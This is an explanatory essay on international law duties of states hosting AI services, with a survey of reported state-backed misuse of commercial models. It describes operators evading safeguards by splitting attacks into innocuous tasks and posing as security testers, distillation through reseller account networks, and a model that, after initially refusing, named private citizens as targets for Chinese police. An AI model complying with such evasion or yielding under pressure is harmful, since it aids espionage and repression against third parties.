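# State duties to stop foreign hostile actors misusing AI services hosted on their territory

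## What is being asked, and of which states?

Companies that build advanced AI models mostly sell access to them over the internet. The models run on the companies' own computers or a cloud provider's, and the customers may be anywhere in the world. Some customers may work for a foreign government, and some of their use of the models may harm another country. A state must not knowingly let others use its territory against the rights of other states, a rule best known from the Corfu Channel case of 1949. It is unsettled whether this rule requires a state to stop hostile governments from misusing AI services hosted on its territory, and states disagree about whether the rule binds them in cyberspace at all.

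### What a provider can and cannot see

A hosted AI service is an AI model that runs on its provider's or a cloud company's computers and that people use over a network. Many use it through a chat page. Programmers and businesses more often use an application programming interface (API), through which their software sends requests to the model and receives answers. The customer opens an account, gives payment details and receives a key, a long secret string that the customer's software attaches to each request along with the request's text (the prompt). The provider's computers run the prompt through the model, return the answer and charge the account. A program can repeat this thousands of times without anyone typing.

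A customer of a hosted AI service never receives the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make it work, so the provider can end the customer's use at any moment by cancelling the access key. Nobody can cut off use of an open-weight model this way, because its developer publishes the weights for anyone to run.

Providers hold a good deal of information about their users. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, keeps logs of API use for up to 30 days by default to catch abuse. The logs may contain prompts, answers and the output of classifiers that automatically flag suspicious content. OpenAI also holds account details, billing information and usage statistics. Like any internet service, it receives a network address with each request so that it can send a reply. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* sets a similar 30-day limit for API users of its Claude models,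 with exceptions for enforcing its usage policy and complying with the law.

Most of this is weak evidence of who the customer is. The account name and payment card may belong to a front company. The network address is that of the last computer in a chain, which may be a server rented for a few hours in an unrelated country. If the customer is a business that has built a product on the model, the provider may see only the business, not the product's users. Prompts reveal more about purpose, but a request to find weak points in a network reads much the same whether it comes from a hired security tester or an intruder. The provider also can't see what the customer does with the answer, because that happens on the customer's own machines.

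Some customers also arrange for the provider to keep less data, usually under the name "zero data retention". Anthropic's *API and data retention* defines this as storing no customer data after the answer is returned, except where needed to comply with the law or combat misuse. OpenAI's version keeps prompts and answers out of the abuse logs and makes the customer responsible for its own users' behaviour. OpenAI still logs changes to users, projects and keys, according to its *Admin and Audit Logs API for the API Platform*. When a customer buys Claude through Amazon's service or Google's, the cloud company processes the data rather than Anthropic, according to *API and data retention*.

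Anthropic has since narrowed that exemption for its strongest models. Under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, in force since 9 June 2026, prompts and answers for those models are kept for 30 days on every platform, although some organisations remain eligible for an exemption. Anthropic says software can detect some misuse, including state-sponsored espionage, only by comparing many requests. Its staff cannot read the stored conversations by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can open them in limited circumstances, such as after an automated system has flagged one. On Amazon's and Google's platforms, the stored data stays with the cloud company.

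A provider that examines requests one at a time could in good faith find nothing wrong with any of them. The government of the country where the computers are located will usually see none of these requests unless the provider reports them or an authority demands them. This is a problem for a legal duty that depends on what a state knew or should have known.

An AI service can have more than one host state, meaning a state on whose territory, or under whose jurisdiction, the service runs. OpenAI lets eligible customers choose where it processes their requests, and the choices include the United States, Europe and the United Arab Emirates. In other places, such as Japan and the United Kingdom, it offers local storage but not local processing. An American company that processes requests on computers in the Emirates could therefore have two host states, the Emirates by territory and the United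 States by jurisdiction.

### One operation, three states

A hypothetical case helps separate the legal questions. The intelligence service of State A employs an operator, who registers with an AI company in State B under the name of a small software firm. The operator pays with the firm's card and connects through a rented server in another country. Over three weeks, the operator's software sends the model several thousand requests to interpret technical data, correct code, write emails in the language of State C, or sort stolen documents. With this help, the operator breaks into the network of a hospital group in State C, copies patient records and disables the laboratory systems, so the hospitals turn ambulances away.

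The company and all its computers are in B. B's government took no part in the attack and has heard nothing about it. Only text leaves B, and it goes to the operator, so no attack traffic passes from B to C.

State-backed operators have used commercial models for comparable work, and governments have considered cases in which one state uses another's territory to harm a third, though not with AI in mind. CCDCOE's *Due diligence*, a page in a legal reference work run by a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, collects their official positions. The African Union's 2024 position includes an obligation not to permit another state to use computer systems on one's territory to commit wrongful acts against a third. Denmark wrote in 2023 that a state may bear responsibility for failing to take adequate measures against a "third State" operating from its territory. A hospital is a plausible test of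 seriousness, since the Czech Republic in 2024 named serious consequences for medical facilities as the sort of harm that could trigger the duty.

### Who answers for what

The case raises three legal questions: whether A is responsible for its operator, whether B is responsible for failing to stop the use of the model, and whether the company is liable under domestic law. Only the second concerns the duty of host states, but people easily mistake an answer to one of the others for an answer about B.

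The standard framework is the *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), written by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty; the UN General Assembly took note of them in December 2001. The Commission distinguished primary obligations, which set out what states must or must not do, from secondary rules, which govern what follows when a state breaks one, and wrote only the secondary rules. Under Article 2, a state commits an internationally wrongful act when an action or omission is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations.

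For A, the difficulty is attribution, which in law means treating someone's conduct as the state's own. (Security specialists use the same word for finding out who carried out an attack, which C would need to do first.) An officer of A's intelligence service is an organ of the state, so A is responsible for the officer's official acts, even those that exceeded orders. A freelance hacker's conduct counts as A's only if A instructed, directed or controlled the hacker in carrying it out. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, requires proof of instructions or effective control for each operation in which a violation occurred. General support is not enough, so a government that pays a group of hackers but lets them choose their own targets may escape responsibility for what they do.

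The Commission's articles do not cover the company's liability, because they exclude the responsibility of non-state entities. The law of B, or perhaps of C, determines whether the hospital group can sue the company or a regulator can fine it. That result does not settle whether B is in breach, because under Article 3 conduct can be internationally wrongful even if it is lawful at home. If B's law allows companies to sell model access to anonymous customers, the company may not be liable even though B is in breach. The company can also be liable when B is not in breach, for example if it breaks a sensible rule that B had done its best to enforce.

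That leaves B. The company is a private business, and private conduct is not as such attributable to a state. The operator works for A. B can therefore be responsible only for its own omission, if it had an obligation to act. Varga (2020), in *Establishing state responsibility in the absence of effective government*, says that a state is responsible for its own failure to prevent or redress the conduct of private actors, and not for the conduct itself. In 1923 assassins on Greek territory killed the chairman and several members of an international commission that was marking out the Greek–Albanian border. A panel of jurists advised the League of Nations that a state is responsible for such a crime only if it neglected reasonable measures to prevent it and to pursue the criminals. The International Law Commission gives the example of a private mob that seizes an embassy. The host government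 is not responsible for the seizure as such, but it is responsible if it failed to take the necessary steps to protect the building or to regain control of it.

B's responsibility, if it exists, also does not depend on proving A's. The clearest example is the International Court of Justice's 2007 judgment in *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime*, a genocide case brought by Bosnia and Herzegovina. The court found that Bosnian Serb forces had committed genocide at Srebrenica in July 1995. It did not attribute the killings to Serbia or find Serbia complicit, but it held that Serbia had violated its obligation to prevent genocide. The precedent is of limited use against B because Serbia's obligation came from a treaty, the Genocide Convention, that specifically required it to prevent genocide. Anyone who accuses B has to find a primary obligation that covers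 foreign misuse of an AI service, and the Commission's articles do not supply one.

Austria's 2024 position, in the CCDCOE collection, contains a cyber example that follows the same logic, with criminals in place of a foreign government. Hackers in one country encrypt the files of another country's foreign ministry and demand a ransom. The victim state traces the activity to the first country but cannot prove that its government was behind the attack. It asks that government to investigate, and the government refuses. In Austria's view, the refusal is itself the violation, so the victim has a legal claim even though it cannot attribute the attack to a state.

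A separate rule covers states that actively help. Under Article 16 of the International Law Commission's text (2001), a state that aids another in a wrongful act is responsible if it knew the circumstances and if the act would also have been wrongful for it to commit. B did not help A and did not know what A was doing, so on these facts B could only be accused of neglect.

### Best efforts or a guaranteed outcome

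If B has an obligation to prevent this kind of harm, how much it must do depends on whether the obligation is one of conduct or of result. A state breaches an obligation of result when the required outcome does not come about, so B would be in breach as soon as the operator entered the hospital network, however careful B had been. An obligation of conduct requires a proper effort, and B would breach it only by failing to do something it could reasonably have done.

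Duties to prevent harm normally belong to the second kind. The Commission described them as best-efforts obligations, under which a state takes all reasonable or necessary measures without guaranteeing that the event will not occur. In 2007 the ICJ said much the same about preventing genocide, holding that no state can be under an obligation to succeed whatever the circumstances. It returned to the distinction in its advisory opinion of 23 July 2025, *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change*. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's *The ICJ and the climate crisis*, the opinion treats cooperating to develop cleaner technology as an obligation of conduct and adopting a national climate policy as an obligation of result. In B's case, a treaty requiring states to pass a law on customer checks for AI services would impose an obligation of result, and anyone could see whether B had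 passed one. A general duty of care would leave room for argument about what was reasonable.

The distinction between obligations of conduct and obligations of result is less clear than it sounds. The Commission cited the case of Colozza, whom an Italian court sentenced to six years in prison although he had no actual notice of the trial. The European Court of Human Rights treated the right to a fair trial as an obligation of result, but then examined what more Italy could have done, which is how one would test an obligation of conduct.

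The type of duty also determines when a breach occurs. Under Article 14, a state breaches an obligation to prevent an event when the event occurs. B could run a lax regime for years and breach no obligation of this kind until an operator did the damage. If the operation continued, the breach might last as long as it did. Other obligations can be breached earlier. A state that has promised by treaty to pass a law breaks that promise by not passing it, even if nobody is harmed.

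### When the host state is the target

In a second case, the same operator, working for A and using the same company in B, breaks into a hospital network in B itself. A's position hardly changes, since it has still attacked a foreign country. But B no longer owes another state a duty to find the operator and close the account, though it has every reason to do so. The Corfu Channel rule protects "the rights of other States", and no other state's rights are at stake.

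B may still owe something to the patients. The Commission's articles cover obligations owed to individuals as well as to states, and the African Union holds that states must protect people on their territory, in line with human rights law, against unlawful cyber operations by foreign governments. But B owes that protection to its own people, and C has not been injured, so C cannot demand it as the injured state.

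Governments wrote most of the existing rules with this second situation in mind. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a business to identify and verify its customers and watch for suspicious use. Export controls restrict which goods, software and technology may go abroad, to whom and for what purpose. Both can keep A's operator away from the model, which benefits C as well as B. But the benefit to C is largely a by-product, and it can fail in ways that B would have no selfish reason to fix.

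The lists of countries and customers that such rules single out reflect B's own disputes, so if A is hostile to C but on good terms with B, A's operator may pass every check that B has devised. B's security service might also discover the account while the operation is under way and prefer to watch the operator rather than cut off access. If the hospital is in B, the government is weighing intelligence against harm to its own people, but if it is in C, B collects the intelligence while C's patients bear the risk. Austria would not leave that choice to B alone, because it holds that a state that becomes aware of such an operation must at least inform the injured state.

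A duty of care also matters when B repeals its customer checks. If B adopted them purely for its own protection, it can drop them when industry complains about the cost, and no foreign state has grounds to object. If B also owes a duty of care to C, C can cite the repeal against B after the next attack.

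## How have state-backed operators used commercial AI services?

The hospital attack described above is invented, but Anthropic detected a real operation much like it in mid-September 2025. State-backed operators have also used commercial models for propaganda, surveillance and weapons work, and Chinese AI companies have used them to train competing models. Most of the public evidence comes from the companies that sold access to these models.

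### Breaking into networks

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes a September operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins.

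The operators used Claude Code, a version of Claude that can run commands on a computer as well as write text. They built a program that split each attack into small technical jobs and gave these to several copies of the model. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The operators also told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and that the attack was a defensive test.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. It based this figure on the pace, volume and pattern of requests, so the figure doesn't show that the group would have failed without Claude. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and preparing to use it, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. People also chose the targets and decided what data to keep.

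The model also made mistakes. It reported obtaining passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Most of the hacking tools were ordinary open-source programs.

The sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Over the next ten days the company banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with authorities. It expressed "high confidence" that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), but Anthropic's thirteen-page report contains no evidence for this. Ten months later the company attributed the same campaign to a "suspected" state-sponsored group. A government that wanted to hold China legally responsible would need much more evidence.

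That later wording comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its best-supported intrusion case is Russian. One operator spoke Russian, the targets and methods fitted Russian state espionage, and Anthropic's findings matched public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western governments tie to Russia's foreign intelligence service. In July 2026, Microsoft described one of the group's methods, which involved hotel Wi-Fi, so part of the account has support from outside Anthropic.

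The Russian group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It took email from at least eight, including a national prosecutor's office, and copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components. It also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. The group used Claude at every stage, from drawing up target lists to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Its AI agents also tested its malware against security products and altered any that was detected until it no longer was. Anthropic does not explain how it noticed the group.

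A Chinese case in the same report is harder to classify. Anthropic describes a "sustained espionage operation" by Chinese-speaking operators, probably based in Changsha, who targeted roughly fifty organisations. Two of the operators were undergraduates, and one member of the group was applying for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company. They searched for unknown flaws in network equipment, and one automated process found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Their intelligence gathering followed Chinese state priorities, but Anthropic does not name any agency that gave them orders.

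Anthropic is also inconsistent about what the group achieved. It first says that the group retrieved citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency, but later says that the group's hands-on intrusions were exclusively against victims in China. If the second statement is right, the case has much less to do with harm to other states.

OpenAI's findings on intrusion have been more modest. In October 2025 it found Russian-language groups trying to improve pieces of malware, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details expanding efforts to disrupt malicious use of AI* (2025). Operators were mostly adding AI to tools they already had rather than designing attacks around it. By contrast, in most of the intrusion cases Anthropic published in 2026, AI agents carried out or coordinated the attack. Models had improved in the meantime, but the contrast may not reflect a trend, because the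 two companies have different customers and choose which cases to publish.

### Propaganda and false fronts

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two influence operations. The first originated in Russia and targeted Latin America. It ran a supposed research body called the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a platform for studying the Indian diaspora in the region. OpenAI believes Russian operators controlled the centre through an invented person named "Mia Clark". The main aim was to damage Ukraine's reputation, though some of the work seemed designed to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia.

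According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign material. They did use it to make fake leaked documents, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). But much of what the centre published seems to have been original research by local employees who did not know they were working for Russians.

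OpenAI nonetheless rated the operation Category Five on the Breakout Scale, the first it had disrupted at that level. The scale has six categories and measures how far an influence operation spreads, starting from a single community on one platform. ChatGPT therefore produced little of the published output of the widest-reaching operation OpenAI had disrupted. The operators' reports to their bosses were probably more useful to investigators than to the campaign. They contained information about campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia, according to Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*. The operators may have exaggerated, however, since they had reason to claim success.

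The second operation came from Iran. Its operators invented seven Western journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). OpenAI banned the accounts behind both operations and reported both to the relevant authorities.

Other operations reached fewer people. In August 2026 OpenAI banned Russian accounts promoting the International Burke Institute, which calls itself an expert community based in Israel. OpenAI reviewed 36 of the institute's articles and found 34 had been copied from elsewhere online (Constantinescu, 2026, *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts in influence operation*). Most posts drew few views, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*, although some associated Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers.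 The institute disputed press coverage of OpenAI's findings. OpenAI put a Chinese-origin campaign about American tariffs in Category One because most of the posts it found got little or no response.

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes nine influence operations, several of them tied to governments. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to write scripts for a radio station and contracts that required staff to be loyal to Russia. The station broadcast the material daily, and Anthropic rated the operation Category Four. A research group that tracks the Wagner mercenary organisation had tipped the company off. The users of three other accounts worked for Iranian propaganda institutions and planned campaigns in several languages. They hid their location but repeatedly told Claude who they worked for.

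Anthropic also linked an account, with high confidence, to officials of the United Arab Emirates. The user ran about 300 fake social media accounts and wrote testimony, without mentioning the Emirates, for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council. Anthropic could not confirm that the testimony reached its audience. The Emirates is a partner of the United States, so checks aimed at American adversaries might have missed this user.

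### Surveillance and weapons

Some of the most serious state uses involve surveillance and recruiting informants rather than hacking or propaganda. Anthropic found a user who tracked Uyghurs in Syria and tried to recruit informants there. The user was probably a contractor for Chinese state security, though Anthropic had low confidence that they were a contractor rather than a state officer. The user spoke no Arabic. Claude wrote messages in the local dialect, translated the replies as they arrived and helped identify people who might be vulnerable to recruitment. In another case, a Chinese municipal security bureau sought the route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver.

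A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance system for the state intelligence service. The system covered all three national mobile networks, with roughly 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, but the finished system runs on local computers with local models, so the ban did not affect it. A weapons group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket. The group's field test apparently failed. Anthropic banned the group's accounts, but it had already built a simulation toolkit that worked without Claude.

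In an Iranian case, the target was the host state. The user compiled public information about US naval ships and personnel into targeting handbooks, and Anthropic reported the activity to government authorities.

### Copying the models

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid outsiders from copying the model this way. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which produced more than 16 million exchanges.

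The laboratories gained access to Anthropic's services through resellers that run large networks of accounts and replace each one that Anthropic bans. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic noticed the campaigns because hundreds of coordinated accounts were sending tens of thousands of similar prompts aimed at the same narrow skill.

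The evidence of who was responsible is more detailed here than in the 2025 espionage case. Anthropic compared network addresses and request data, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own services. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched data from the Moonshot accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. The timing of the third campaign fitted MiniMax's published product plans, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. None of the three companies had publicly responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. According to Just Security, OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek employees to a US congressional committee.

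By September Anthropic had detected further campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories, including all three from February.

| Laboratory | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none reported | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
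| Zhipu | none reported | over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | none reported | over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no figure |

The seventh laboratory, SenseTime, bought records of other people's conversations with Claude. The counts cover different periods, and Anthropic had improved its detection by September, so they do not give a reliable growth rate.

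Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own models' output. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests this way in one ten-day period. One came from a user, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, who wanted to analyse video of a person under surveillance. That user had no reason to think that an American service was involved, so a state-backed operator can use a hosted AI service without knowing it.

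Distillation probably does not belong with the other cases. The laboratories are companies, and Anthropic has not published evidence that the Chinese government instructed or controlled these campaigns. The immediate victim is the provider, in the host state. A third state would be harmed only if somebody later used the resulting model against it. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the matter, because the laboratories are its competitors and it used the February findings to argue for export controls on advanced chips.

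### How much the providers can see

The published cases cannot show how common state misuse is. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel examples, not typical ones. In its work on biological risks, Anthropic also did a broader review of 30 days of activity linked to "adversarial state institutions" and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, although some had possible military uses, so a foreign state connection by itself is a poor sign of misuse.

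Each provider also sees only its own service, so Anthropic, for example, has to rely on public sources to find out who read a propaganda article. Operators often divide their work between models, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports, so one provider may see only part of an operation. Stolen access keys disguise even that part, because the activity appears to come from the key's rightful owner. One French-speaking political hacker, with no reported state link, ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys.

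Outsiders can check some of this because the September 2026 report, unlike the November 2025 one, includes web domains and other technical traces that security companies can compare with their own records. But the provider does not share the conversations or most of the evidence about who was behind an account.

Providers have an incentive to publish dramatic cases, which make their models look powerful and their staff vigilant, but they may leave out embarrassing ones. Anthropic has published some failures, including a case in which Claude refused to produce a report for Chinese police on suppressing unrest, but after further prompting wrote guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control". Publishing such failures makes the company's reports more credible, though nobody outside it knows what it left out.

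### What the models added

No provider has compared an operation that used AI with the same operation carried out without it. Anthropic tries to judge how much harm AI added by looking at an operation's speed, scale and depth, but its case studies mostly describe what the operators did with the model. It found no attack that depended on an entirely new technique. Anthropic believes AI has reduced the labour and skill an attack requires, but a person still directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins.

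The case that AI made a real difference is strongest where an operator plainly lacked a skill, as with the recruiter in Syria who spoke no Arabic. It is also fairly strong for the Russian hackers, who used AI agents for the repetitive work of rebuilding malware. It is weak for most propaganda, because the models made it easier to write but not to reach readers. According to Anthropic, propaganda had the widest genuine reach where state media already had an audience.

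In one case described by OpenAI, a person associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). The operation went ahead without ChatGPT's help. The wider effort had hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese models running on its own computers, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026).

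The operators' persistence suggests that they value the American models. After Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second set. In May 2026 Anthropic also shut out a platform that sold access to scientists at civilian and military institutions in countries where Anthropic does not offer service. The platform's operator was back within days. This persistence does not show how much extra harm the operators caused.

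Nearly all of this evidence concerns weaker models. Anthropic found only one case of misuse of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, in the operations it has publicly reported, and that case involved distillation.

### What governments were told

Providers that report informing a government did so after finding the operation. In the 2025 espionage case, Anthropic contacted authorities during its ten-day investigation, when the group had already broken into some of its targets. Anthropic credits two of its 2026 discoveries to outside tips and none to a government. One tip came from the Wagner researchers, and the other came from OpenAI and concerned a domestic campaign in Kenya.

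Anthropic says generally that it shared intelligence with authorities "where appropriate", and specifically mentions doing so for the Iranian naval case and the scientists' platform. For the Emirati operation, it mentions sharing technical traces only with industry partners. It usually does not say which country's authorities it told, or whether they warned the state under attack. A report to a foreign police force would not necessarily inform the host government.

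## Where does the duty to prevent harm from one's territory come from?

Two groups of cases bear on what international law requires of a government when a provider reports a foreign operation, and on whether a government that received no report should have found out for itself. The first, which includes Corfu Channel, concerns states that let others use their territory to violate a third state's rights. The second grew out of disputes about pollution and produced the no-harm rule, under which a state must take care that activities under its jurisdiction do not cause significant harm in other states. *‘Cyber Due Diligence’* (Coco and de Souza Dias, 2021) treats these as separate rules that share a standard of reasonable effort, known as due diligence.

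### Warships from neutral ports

The idea is older than either rule. Ridings, in *La diligence due en droit international*, traces it to nineteenth-century disputes over neutrality and the protection of foreigners. The best known arose from the American Civil War, when the Confederacy obtained warships from builders in neutral Britain. One, the *Alabama*, reportedly captured and destroyed seventy American vessels.

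In 1871 Britain and the United States agreed to put the American claims to five arbitrators, and their treaty set the rules for the case. A neutral government had to use due diligence to stop anyone in its jurisdiction from equipping a ship if the government had "reasonable ground to believe" that the ship would be used to fight a country with which it was at peace.

In *The Geneva Award in the "Alabama" Claims* (1872), the arbitrators found that Britain had failed to use due diligence to stop the *Alabama* from leaving its territory. American diplomats had warned the British government while the ship was under construction, but the government ordered its detention too late for the order to be carried out. The arbitrators held that a neutral must exercise diligence "in exact proportion to the risks" that its failure would create for the states at war. They also rejected Britain's defense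 that its own laws gave it too little power to act. Britain had to pay $15.5 million in gold.

The arbitrators cleared Britain over several Confederate ships. They held it responsible for the *Shenandoah* only from the time of its stay in Melbourne, where the ship secretly took on more men.

The award has a weakness as a precedent because its rules came from the treaty, and Britain accepted them for the arbitration while denying that they had been law during the war. In 1907, states replaced "due diligence" in the equivalent rule of Hague Convention XIII, on neutrality at sea, with a requirement that a neutral use "the means at its disposal". A warship is also easy to recognise, and few requests to an AI model are as obvious. The arbitrators wrote of cases in which a vessel "carries with it its own condemnation", so that a neutral government does not owe it the courtesy of prior notice.

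### The mines in the Corfu Channel

On 22 October 1946, two British cruisers and two destroyers sailed north through Albanian waters in the strait between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu. The Royal Navy had cleared the channel of mines in 1944 and checked it again in 1945. The destroyer *Saumarez* struck a mine, and the *Volage* struck another while towing it. Britain's claim listed 44 dead and 42 injured, although the International Court of Justice's summary, *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)*, gives 45 dead. Three weeks after the explosions, British minesweepers found 22 mines in the same channel.

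Britain first argued that Albania had laid the mines, but offered no evidence, and Albania had only a few launches and motor boats. It then argued that two Yugoslav warships had laid them with Albania's connivance. A former Yugoslav officer testified that he had seen the ships loading mines. The International Court of Justice's *Judgment of 9 April 1949* held that the evidence fell short of the certainty required for so grave a charge. The court never established who laid the mines.

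Britain's remaining argument was that Albania must have known about the minelaying, whoever did it. The court agreed and held Albania responsible by eleven votes to five.

An unlawful act on a state's territory does not by itself show that the state knew or should have known of it, and does not shift the burden of proof. But the state may have to explain what it did to find out, and cannot simply plead ignorance. A foreign victim cannot investigate there, so it may rely on circumstantial evidence if that evidence leaves no reasonable doubt.

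One of the two kinds of evidence against Albania concerned its behaviour. Albania watched the strait closely and had fired towards British cruisers that May. After the mines were found, it protested strongly about the British minesweepers but not about the mines, although anyone who had laid them without its consent would have seriously violated its sovereignty. It also opened no investigation, whereas Greece appointed a commission at once.

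The rest of the evidence concerned what Albanian look-outs could see. Naval experts estimated that the minelayers had spent at least two hours in the area, and the nearest mine was 500 metres from the shore. In January 1949 the experts sent a blacked-out motor ship past one of the look-out posts on a moonless night, and observers on shore clearly saw and heard it. The court concluded that nobody could have laid the minefield without the Albanian government's knowledge.

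The judges assumed in Albania's favour that the mines had been laid only the night before, which might have left no time for a general warning to shipping. But a look-out reported the British squadron at about one o'clock, almost two hours before the first explosion, and the Albanian authorities did not try to warn it. The court called these failures "grave omissions".

The court based Albania's duty to warn on three principles: elementary considerations of humanity, the freedom of maritime communication, and every state's obligation not to "allow knowingly its ..." to violate other states' rights. The third has become the standard statement of the duty to prevent harm, but the court cited no authority for it. It had little need to argue the point because Albania's counsel had conceded that Albania would be responsible if it had known in time to warn the ships. The court did not decide whether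 Albania should also have stopped the minelayers.

The court unanimously held that the Royal Navy had violated Albanian sovereignty by sweeping the channel for mines without consent, since Albania's neglect did not entitle Britain to enforce the law itself.

### Knowing and being able to act

In later cases the court asked what a government could have done as well as what it knew. In November 1979, militants seized the American embassy in Tehran. The court's 1980 judgment did not attribute the initial attack to Iran, but held Iran responsible for failing to protect the embassy. The Iranian authorities knew of their obligations, had received the embassy's calls for help and had the means to respond. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), says the judgment extended Corfu Channel's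 reasoning. But Iran's duty to protect diplomats came from specifically worded treaties, so the judgment is less useful where no treaty applies.

In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the court considered a US accusation that Nicaragua had let weapons pass through its territory to rebels in El Salvador. It accepted that some arms had crossed Nicaragua up to early 1981, but not that the government was responsible for them. It also observed that the United States had failed to stop the traffic with far greater resources, so Nicaragua could hardly have done better. Scholars sometimes misread the judgment. Coco and de Souza Dias, for example, cite an earlier scholar's view that the court found Nicaragua responsible for tolerating the traffic. Buchan (2016), in *Cyberspace, Non-State Actors and the Obligation to Prevent Transboundary Harm*, cites the same passage to show that the duty extends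 to states through which harm merely passes, but it is better authority for the limits of the duty.

The court reached a similar result in part of *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2005). Uganda complained that Congo had tolerated anti-Ugandan rebels in the mountains along their border. The court rejected the complaint for the years before 1997, because neither government had been able to control that remote area and inaction there did not amount to toleration. The court did find Uganda responsible for failing to prevent abuses in the Congolese district of Ituri, because Uganda's army occupied the district and an occupying army has specific duties to maintain order.

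The International Court of Justice held that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent the Srebrenica genocide. Because Srebrenica is in Bosnia, the duty depended on Serbia's "capacity to influence" the killers rather than on control of its own territory. The court assessed that capacity by how close Serbia was to the events and how strong its political, military and financial links with the Bosnian Serb forces were. Serbia could not defend itself by arguing that its best efforts would have failed, because several states acting together might have succeeded. Its duty to act began when it learned, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk of genocide.

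A host state may have no influence over a foreign operator misusing an AI service but a great deal over the company that provides it, which can cancel the operator's access. The state's capacity to prevent harm would then be closer to Iran's outside the embassy than to the Congo's in its mountains, at least once it knew which account to close.

### Smoke, rivers and the climate

The no-harm rule began with a dispute over a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, whose fumes damaged farmland across the American border. Canada and the United States went to arbitration, and in 1941 the tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or permit its use, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, if the consequences are serious and the evidence of injury is clear and convincing. The tribunal also set up a regime to control the smelter's future emissions. The case differed greatly from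 that of Albania's minefield, because the smelter was a lawful private business and nobody had intended the damage.

The International Court of Justice recognised in its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons that states have a general obligation to ensure that activities under their jurisdiction and control respect the environment of other states and of areas beyond any state's control. It said this obligation was part of international environmental law.

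*Pulp Mills* (2010) made the obligation more specific. Argentina complained that Uruguay had authorised two mills on the river between them without following the procedures in their 1975 treaty, and that the mills would pollute the river. The court found that Uruguay had broken the procedural rules but not the rules on pollution. It said due diligence requires a state to adopt suitable laws and to be vigilant in enforcing them and in supervising public and private operators. It also held that a state must carry out an environmental impact assessment when a proposed industrial activity risks significant harm across a border.

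In the same judgment, the court traced the environmental duty of prevention to "the due diligence that is required of a State in its territory", citing Corfu Channel. That gives some support to the view that the two groups of cases apply one underlying principle. But the court used Corfu Channel to explain where the environmental rule came from, and did not apply that rule to other kinds of harm.

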